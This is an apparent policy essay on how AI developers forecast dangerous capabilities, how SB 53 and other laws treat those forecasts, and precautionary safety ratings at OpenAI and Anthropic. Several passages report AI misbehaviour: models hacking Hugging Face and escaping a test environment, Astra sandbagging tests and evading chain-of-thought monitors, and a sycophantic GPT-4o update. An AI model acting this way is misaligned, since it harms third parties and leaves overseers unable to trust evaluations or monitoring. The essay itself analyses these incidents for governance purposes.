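| Assumptions | No answers leaked into the training data; no further training after 15 August; OpenAI's testers get as much out of the model as a skilled attacker would |
| Evidence against it | A score outside the range, or an outside team that beats OpenAI's score on the same budget within three months of release |
| Consequence | OpenAI will treat success on half or more as reaching the Critical threshold |

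If OpenAI had published this table, its announcement on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical would not have been a surprise. If it had written 5% where the table has 60%, people could fairly ask what it had missed in August. The last row would also have addressed Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, which was that readers couldn't tell which score would have changed the conclusion.

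A single result can rarely show that a probability was wrong. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a company that gave 20% to something that then happened may have been right, and it takes a run of forecasts to find out. This is why the form asks for a range and contrary evidence as well as a probability. A score of 800 would be far outside the range and suggest faulty reasoning, not only bad luck.

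A company that wants to avoid making a testable forecast could still fill in the form with vague words like "meaningful" and "substantial". A regulator could catch this easily by inventing half a dozen possible test results and asking two reviewers, working separately, which of them would make the forecast true. If the reviewers disagreed, the regulator would send the forecast back to the company to be rewritten.

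### What current law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. Its AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories whose models pose serious risks divide each risk into tiers. They must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

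This covers much of the table above. A company that wrote "2027 to 2030" for loss of control and crossed the tier in 2026 would have an error on record to explain. But companies send the framework to the European Commission's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, so the public may never see the estimate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

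The Code also sets a standard for the quality of the work. According to METR's (2025) template safety framework, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. The Code defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", a level above best practice. A company that forecasts no worse than its rivals could therefore still fall short if researchers had published better methods that the whole industry ignored.

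The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds and how they use the results to choose protections. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation.

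A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing its method and then reporting what it found, without making any prediction. It does not have to publish until deployment, when it may already have been using the model internally for months. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

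OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and the incident had not triggered any of SB 53's disclosure rules. In August 2026, the company called for the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal would have developers monitor such models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, but it would not have them state beforehand what they expect the models to be able to do.

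New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a report on each model. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services keeps the register and oversees incident reports.

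Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch says also takes effect in 2027. The gaps in these laws could end up in federal law too, because OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the federal government codify all three, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, defends the general design of SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that governments may entrench bad policies if they regulate early and leave people exposed if they regulate late. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to build the capacity to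 check them. They also consider it an open question how detailed the frameworks will be, and expect early decisions to settle it for years.

Their defence is reasonable, but "trust but verify" requires claims that can be checked. An official can check whether a company ran the tests it described, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to forecast their models' capabilities, so the evidence it collects will be of little help in judging which companies understand their own models. Asking companies to include checkable forecasts in their frameworks would fix this, and it looks compatible with the law as written, since developers must already describe how they assess thresholds.

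### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 regulates the predictions that companies choose to make. It bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The penalties section mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the first ban seems to face no fine under SB 53.

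To use the exception, a company must have been both honest and reasonable. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the model can. If the developer sincerely believed this but had tested only the version that refuses dangerous questions, it was honest but probably not reasonable, so the exception doesn't apply. Nor does it apply if excellent tests supported the statement but the executives who made it privately expected the opposite. A developer that tested well, believed the results and was wrong is protected, however bad the consequences. The exception follows the distinction between wrong, careless and dishonest forecasts quite closely, excusing only those that were merely wrong.

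The phrase "under the circumstances" most naturally refers to the time when the company made its statement, which would rule out judging it in hindsight, but SB 53 does not make this explicit. It also does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. A lot will depend on documents. When a company redacts something it publishes, SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted text for five years, but there is no such rule for test logs, draft forecasts or memos from staff who disagreed. A company that destroyed all of these on a regular schedule would be destroying both its own best defence and the state's best evidence.

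Several limits narrow the ban. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The ban would not cover a false forecast about ordinary fraud. The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. It added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a similar analysis from the California Legislature. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

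The ban also favours vague statements. "The model does not reach our threshold" can be false if the company has defined the threshold, and "we are 90% confident that it does not" is false if the company was less confident than that. But it is hard to see how "we cannot rule it out" could be false, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer it.

A company's safest course might be to say nothing. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether the ban gives companies a reason to keep quiet. One comment was that companies already have reasons to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, and a reply was that they can always have more. One participant concluded that the penalty does more good than harm if the law also makes companies describe the risk in enough detail, and thought that SB 53 probably does. That seems right for the published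 assessments but less convincing for forecasts, which SB 53 doesn't require companies to make.

Companies have good reason for this fear. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and used OpenAI's own warnings against it, noting that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The good-faith exception gives no general protection here, because it applies only to SB 53's own bans, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation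 of the Unfair Competition Law, as well as any profits from the alleged violations.

One remedy would be to extend the good-faith exception to other laws for any forecast that a company files in a checkable form, much as American securities law already protects some honest forecasts by companies. The protection should cover only the forecast. If a company predicts a 60% chance that its model will be able to break into hospitals and then takes no precautions, a court should be able to hold the inaction against it. Filing no forecast should also put a company at a disadvantage. A court could then let the plaintiff's experts say what a competent forecast would have been, and leave the company to argue with them.

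### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI, which tests the part of SB 53 that requires companies to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to comply with the law. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, published in Fortune, that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model on all four risks and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. Each tier has different protections.

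The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or Astra in September. It counted at least three violations of SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that companies choose these rules themselves and the law only requires companies to follow them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework, an older policy, is still the basis for managing the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices line up with particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older policy and gave Astra its Critical rating there. But the Midas Project says that policy has no assessment for loss of control. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment.

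This allegation looks stronger than the one from February. SB 53 names evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, so OpenAI can't easily argue that the missing category falls outside the law. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it would have to explain why its published summaries left out the results, since SB 53 requires companies to disclose the results of assessments they carry out under their frameworks. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken its own policy. Its best argument is probably that it did equivalent work under other headings, which a court could test by reading the files. If the court treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

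Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can bring such a case. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and said that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November is about the Hugging Face attack. It accuses OpenAI of deceptive promises about safety, but the case described in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) is about missing safeguards and monitoring, not missing risk tiers. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

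Whatever a court would decide, the missing tiers make it harder to judge OpenAI later. A tier for loss of control, dated June or early July, would have shown what the company believed about that risk just before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Testing whether a developer can predict its model

Forecasts about disasters are hard to check because disasters are rare. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests checking forecasters' predictions of test results, which are produced all the time. He calls this a prediction evaluation. His reasoning is that a developer that can't predict how its model will do on one more batch of tests probably can't predict what the model will do when millions of people use it.

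Chan describes how a regulator could test developers' predictions if they needed a licence to release high-risk models. The developer submits its model and its own test results. The regulator uses these to build new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run the new tests, describes each test in detail, and asks whether the model will pass. Somebody then runs the tests and compares the results with the staff's predictions. If the predictions were poor, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

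Chan would compare yes-or-no answers with chance, or 50%. With 50 questions, a developer who only guessed would get 32 or more right about 3% of the time, so a score of 32 is decent evidence of some understanding. But chance can be far too easy a standard. If the model fails nine tests in ten, answering "no" every time would score 90%. Chan also suggests a better comparison, with a control group of people who know only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A developer with full access to its own model ought to beat them.

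Chan acknowledges that a developer that doubts its tests are representative could simply run more of them and skip the predictions. He also acknowledges that people might be so uniformly bad at predicting results that the scores fail to distinguish one company from another. That finding would still be useful, because a court would then know not to expect much foresight from anyone. Developers could find out cheaply by trying prediction evaluations on themselves, as Chan recommends.

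The proposal gives companies a reason to inflate their forecasts. A regulator will want to punish underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so companies would predict that their models can do everything. Chan offers two remedies. The regulator can grade the reasoning as well as the answer, so that a high estimate with vague support scores badly, or it can look for companies that consistently overestimate across many evaluations. Tying forecasts to consequences, as in the last row of the table, would also help. If a forecast above some level obliges the company to switch on expensive safeguards, the company has a reason not to inflate it.

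The AI researcher Alex Turner has proposed going further and barring developers from building powerful models whose behaviour they can't predict. A prediction evaluation could test whether they can. The proposal is attractive because it would require developers to show that they understand their models, rather than leaving critics to show that a model is dangerous, as they must now.

The pass mark is hard to set because developers can predict loss almost perfectly but rare dangerous behaviour hardly at all. Every developer would pass a test on loss, while a test on dangerous behaviour might exclude them all. A strict test would have much the same effect as the halt that Barnett and Thiergart's rule would bring about, and people who would welcome that should defend it as a halt. A more workable test would tie the pass mark to the stakes, with harder questions about models that come close to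 a capability threshold. The regulator would have to choose the questions, since companies would pick ones they could answer.

### Forecasts before and during training

A forecast can't be checked until the model is finished, when the developer has spent most of the money and will be reluctant to accept bad news. A regulator could ask for the forecast before training starts, covering the expected loss, a range of scores on named tests, and the dangerous abilities the developer thinks it can rule out. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecast of GPT-4's programming scores before it had finished training the model.

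The first forecast will often be poor, because companies change their data and methods during development. They should be free to revise it at fixed points, such as the end of pretraining and the start of safety testing, as long as they keep every earlier version. The revisions may be more informative than the original forecast. If a company's estimate of its model's hacking ability rose at every stage but its safety budget stayed the same, an investigator would want to know why.

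A forecast made that early contains trade secrets, since rivals could learn from it how large the next model is, when it will appear and what it is meant to be good at. Companies can reasonably refuse to publish this, but that doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator. SB 53 already provides a confidential channel for assessments of internal use and exempts them from California's public records law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential safety reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have.

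A company can keep its forecast secret and still let the public check later that the text hasn't changed. It first publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the document and that nobody can use to recover the text. When the company releases the forecast a year or two later, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the hashes match. But a dishonest company could prepare five contradictory forecasts, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the one that proved most accurate. The regulator should therefore number the filings and insist on eventually seeing all of them.

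Developers could also report precursor abilities as soon as they see them. Each developer would list the precursors it expects, set a threshold score for each, and notify the regulator when a model reaches any of those scores. This requires less foresight than the other proposals because the developer only has to recognise something that has already happened. It would also give some warning to other developers and to the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

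The warning could leave very little time to secure anything. OpenAI's August statement about Astra was a notice of roughly this kind, and the threshold finding followed in under four weeks. The list of precursors can also be wrong, but a wrong list on file is still useful to an investigator, who can compare it with what other experts were saying at the time.

### Rules triggered by forecasts

In all of these schemes, the developer makes the forecast and has an interest in the answer. Abaluck proposes that a government agency or its contractor instead build a set of forecasting programs on top of existing frontier models. These "evaluators" could read, but not change, every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the lab goes ahead with its current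 plans.

The probabilities would go onto a dashboard. If they rose above a set level, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing further frontier development while people carried out an audit. The lab could resume once the estimated probability of disaster if it resumed had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Abaluck favors acting on forecasts because rules triggered only when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability may take effect too late, especially if nobody was measuring that ability.

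The scheme depends on AI models forecasting well enough. Abaluck updated an existing comparison of human and machine forecasters and found that the best models had improved since 2024. They now seem to forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but still worse than people with proven records of accurate forecasting. Nobody collected human forecasts on the newer questions, so he linked the two periods using models that appeared in both. He would use expert human forecasts alongside the evaluators until the models caught up. He would also start by checking whether inside information gives the evaluators an advantage on ordinary questions, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

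He also wants practice questions closer to the real danger. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview code that trains a small neural network and asked it to make the training faster. The model achieved a speedup of about 52 times, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. An evaluator could predict how the next model will do on a harder version of the task. This is a sensible way to test evaluators' forecasting, but predicting benchmark results accurately doesn't guarantee that they can forecast epidemics, and catastrophes will always be too rare to test that directly.

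Abaluck largely leaves open what level of risk should trigger a shutdown. He writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action, which few people would dispute, and that much lower levels could also justify a shutdown. The right level depends on how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and better forecasts won't settle that.

Trade secrets are a bigger worry here than anywhere else, because a rival's model might be reading a lab's entire code. Abaluck would run the evaluators on secure machines with no outgoing connection, and would let out only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. A lab might also hide things from the evaluators to avoid a pause, so he proposes regular audits to check that they have seen everything. For deliberate concealment, he proposes large fines, loss of permission to train or release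 frontier models, and criminal charges in serious cases. Frontier models might also hide code from the evaluators or collude with them. He would use several evaluators of different origins and not tell the labs which ones, but he doubts anyone can prevent evasion entirely.

The forecasts would help settle arguments about blame even if no regulator ever used them to pause anything. The sealed explanations would record what a forecaster with access to the company's files had expected, week by week, before anybody knew the outcome. If the evaluators had given a dangerous ability a 30% chance of appearing while the company was telling the public it was very unlikely, the company would have to justify its public statement. If every evaluator had put the chance below 1%, bad luck would be a much more plausible defence, though evaluators built on similar models may all have missed the ability for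 the same reason.

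## What to do when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

How careful a developer is depends largely on what it does about the doubt that remains after testing. Suppose two developers test similar models, and each honestly estimates a 20% chance that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One releases the model with its usual protections. The other adds classifiers that block dangerous biology and keeps testing. If both models turn out to have the ability, the two forecasts were equally good, but only the first developer looks careless.

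Taking precautions before a danger is confirmed also makes forecasting errors less harmful. A developer that protects a model as though it were dangerous can be wrong about the danger without anyone getting hurt. Waiting for proof means relying on tests that, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### The choices and their costs

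More elicitation is the only option on the developer's list that can remove the doubt, but it is much better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, partly because testers have far less time than attackers. For ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code, OpenAI had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version that doesn't refuse requests. That is at most 35 hours, while a determined group could spend months. A model might also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted, but it still makes low scores less reassuring.

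A safety margin means adding protections before test scores reach the threshold. In an invented example, a company's threshold is success on 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The company thinks skilled outsiders might get 10 points more out of the model than its own testers did, that the model will gain 6 points before the next round of tests, and that the score could be off by 4. These add up to 20 points, so it should add protections at 30%. The drawback is that some models scoring between 30% and 50% will get protections they don't need.

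It is hard to know how big the margin should be. Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, used a sixfold buffer in scale. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, and that it had used rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. A margin like this is reliable only if developers can predict how a model's dangerous abilities change with scale, which is one of the things they predict worst.

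A developer can also treat an unresolved case as if the model had crossed the capability threshold. This reverses the burden of proof, because the company has to show that the model is safe enough for weaker protections. The protections can block harmless users' work, and the company has to pay for the extra computing. The company also needs to have the protections ready. Good classifiers take time to build and test, so a company that starts only when the doubt arises may not have them when they are needed.

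Restricting access limits the number of people who could misuse a model, and lets the developer learn from a small group before deciding whether to give others access. But it also excludes many people who would use the model well, such as whoever maintains the computers at a small hospital. It also does nothing to prevent theft of the model, or to limit what the model might do inside the company.

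Delay is usually the choice that hurts a developer most, since rivals keep working and the developer earns nothing from the model. It is worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to test the model or strengthen its protections. A developer that delays should therefore say what conditions must be met before it resumes.

### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic prepared for uncertainty about Claude Opus 4's capabilities before the model existed. One of its safety thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it judged the model far enough below this threshold not to need stronger protections. But the model had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, so Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced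 model stronger protections, called ASL-3, even if nobody had yet shown that it needed them.

By the launch in May, Anthropic knew that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, and observed that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to it. It applied the ASL-3 protections and kept testing, and could remove them if they proved unnecessary.

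This was a good decision on the evidence Anthropic had. It was also selective. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same generation that had improved more modestly, did not come near the threshold. The execution was weaker, because Anthropic left the classifiers off for its feedback contractors for eleven months.

Two months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The evidence in OpenAI's system card is mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, though all of them beat the average human expert. On a test of fixing laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other OpenAI model but lower than the median scientist with a doctorate. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten very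 hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts thought that the agent could greatly help graduate students, but also that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Some of the low scores were hard to interpret. During SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. A company could have used those results as an excuse to avoid the High rating.

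OpenAI instead reasoned from the trend. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and although each recent improvement looked minor, OpenAI believed that several together could push a model past it. Five successive gains of 10%, for example, compound to 61%, even though no model looks much better than the last. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could therefore cross a threshold without noticing a large change.

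In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised the rating as an example for other developers. OpenAI made the same precautionary choice the next month for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

### When tests look good and testers are uneasy

OpenAI had handled doubt much less well in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem.

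OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began withdrawing the update the next day. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

That admission doesn't prove carelessness, because OpenAI made it after seeing the outcome. Testers often have vague misgivings, and a company that held back a release every time would release very little. OpenAI could also withdraw the update within days, which nobody can do with a weapons recipe that has already reached a user. A developer can reasonably accept more doubt when it can undo the release.

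Even so, I think the charge of carelessness mostly holds, mainly because OpenAI could learn very little from the users' approval. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a sycophantic update and a merely pleasant one would both have done well in the trial. The approval therefore couldn't outweigh a warning, even a vague one. OpenAI also had reasons to check for sycophancy in particular. Its staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and the company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Yet its release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI could have reduced its uncertainty by writing one, though that would have taken some effort.

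OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the other measurements look good. In September 2026, it delayed another new model because of security concerns its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The delay is at least consistent with the promise.

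### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic knew that Claude Mythos Preview could hack, but not whether a wide release would help defenders or attackers more. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's maintainers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work only.

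Anthropic had also been careful about internal use. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Wide internal use began on 24 February. A day is short, but the review mattered because restricting customers' access removes few of the risks of internal use.

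In biology, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons. Experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, which Anthropic counts as a meaningful sign of that ability. But when biologists used the model to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered anything below 1.8 notable. It applied strong classifiers despite this uncertainty. For the higher CB-2 threshold, Anthropic gave the kind of number that Mowshowitz later found missing for Mythos 5.2. It would have counted a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them, as a meaningful sign, but no expert gave a 4.

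Anthropic states in a footnote to the same system card that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic deserves credit for doing more than its rules required, but those rules did not cover what was probably the most important release decision the company had made. Outsiders had no written standard to check the decision against, and nothing in the policy would have stopped Anthropic from making the model generally available.

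OpenAI already had a rule for hacking capabilities when it faced a similar problem with Astra. Its Critical threshold covers models that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. A few days of testing in early August 2026 showed large gains. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it announced this the next day. It stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent.

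OpenAI's two-week training pause was separate from these measures, although news coverage often treated them as a single response to Astra's abilities. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and it also covered other models. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August once new security requirements were in place, which is the kind of condition that makes a delay useful.

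The precautions used computing power and delayed research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring consumed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 18 August, many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The delay to Astra's release is harder to measure because OpenAI had never announced a date. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

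By then, further tests had removed the doubt about Astra's ability. Astra had taken over a computer through a well-protected browser that opened a single file, and had gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this proof, it would have spent most of August running a Critical model under weaker controls. The precautions would have been right even if Astra had fallen short, because the company could not have known the results on 7 August.

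OpenAI still had doubts about its safeguards when it released Astra. Several of these safeguards depend on other programs reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. The OpenAI safety overview reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI points out that Astra is also less likely to break security rules. That is a fair reply, but it makes the case for release depend heavily on tests of how the model tends to behave, and a court examining a later failure would want to see how good those tests were.

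### Can outsiders trust precaution?

Critics of precaution object first that every false alarm takes a useful tool away from someone. In cybersecurity, that person may be defending a system that attackers already have the means to break into. This is a good argument for choosing less restrictive precautions where they are sufficient. ASL-3 safeguards, for example, blocked a narrow range of biology content and let Anthropic release Opus 4 on schedule. The argument is much weaker against precaution in general, because the harms that precaution is meant to prevent are large and often permanent. Negligence law also weighs the burden of taking care against the risk.

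A more cynical objection is that calling a model too dangerous to release is excellent advertising. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for expected sales of shares to the public when they made their safety decisions in August, and investors may hear "dangerous" as "powerful". The suspicion is reasonable, but outsiders usually can't determine a company's motives, and a company can want both safety and attention. It's more useful to look at what the company gave up. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI suspended research it badly wanted to do. Outside measurements help too. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploits, which makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's warning as publicity.

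I find the objection about measurement more worrying. If a company can always say that it "cannot rule out" a capability and switch on some safeguards, it has little reason to develop tests that would show whether the model has it. There are already signs of this in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which explains that the company may analyse in less detail whether the model has crossed a threshold if protections for that threshold are already in place. Leaving the question open may also let a company avoid duties that apply only after a confirmed crossing. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post about Opus 4, asked whether treating the model "as if" it had reached ASL-3 meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment.

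Anthropic's approach of applying stronger safeguards when it can't rule out a dangerous capability makes sense as long as those safeguards are strong enough for a model that has the capability. Whether the model actually has it then makes no difference to how it should be protected. But there is always a higher threshold, and the protections for that one may not exist yet. When Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3, it still had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. So a developer that adopts one level of safeguards as a precaution still has to test whether the model needs the next.

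Regulators could make it harder to leave cases open indefinitely by requiring every "cannot rule out" finding to come with a list of tests that might settle it and a date for publishing the results. If the date passed without an answer, the company would have to treat the model as having crossed the capability threshold for all purposes, including any duties it would prefer to avoid. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, resolving the question in 25 days, though it had not set a deadline.

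### What the frameworks now promise

Anthropic used to have a clear rule for unresolved cases. When it launched Opus 4, it explained that it had to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. An investigator could check compliance fairly easily by asking whether Anthropic had made that determination and, if not, whether the protections were in place.

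The rule became harder to follow as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to the one it would have required if the model had crossed. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

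Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) still requires the company to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts less emphasis than before on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgment of risk, which the company publishes in regular Risk Reports. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

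| Ability or use | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections of that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security that can resist much stronger attackers |
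| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and on the overall risk | A strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and assess the models' alignment | Security against top-tier states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

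Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit on its own to those in the right-hand column. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same.

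The argument has some force, but any developer can use it, including the ones Anthropic is worried about. It also gives no way to judge how much risk a company may take before the danger from its own model outweighs the danger of falling behind. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic can therefore do what OpenAI did in August, but the policy doesn't require it to.

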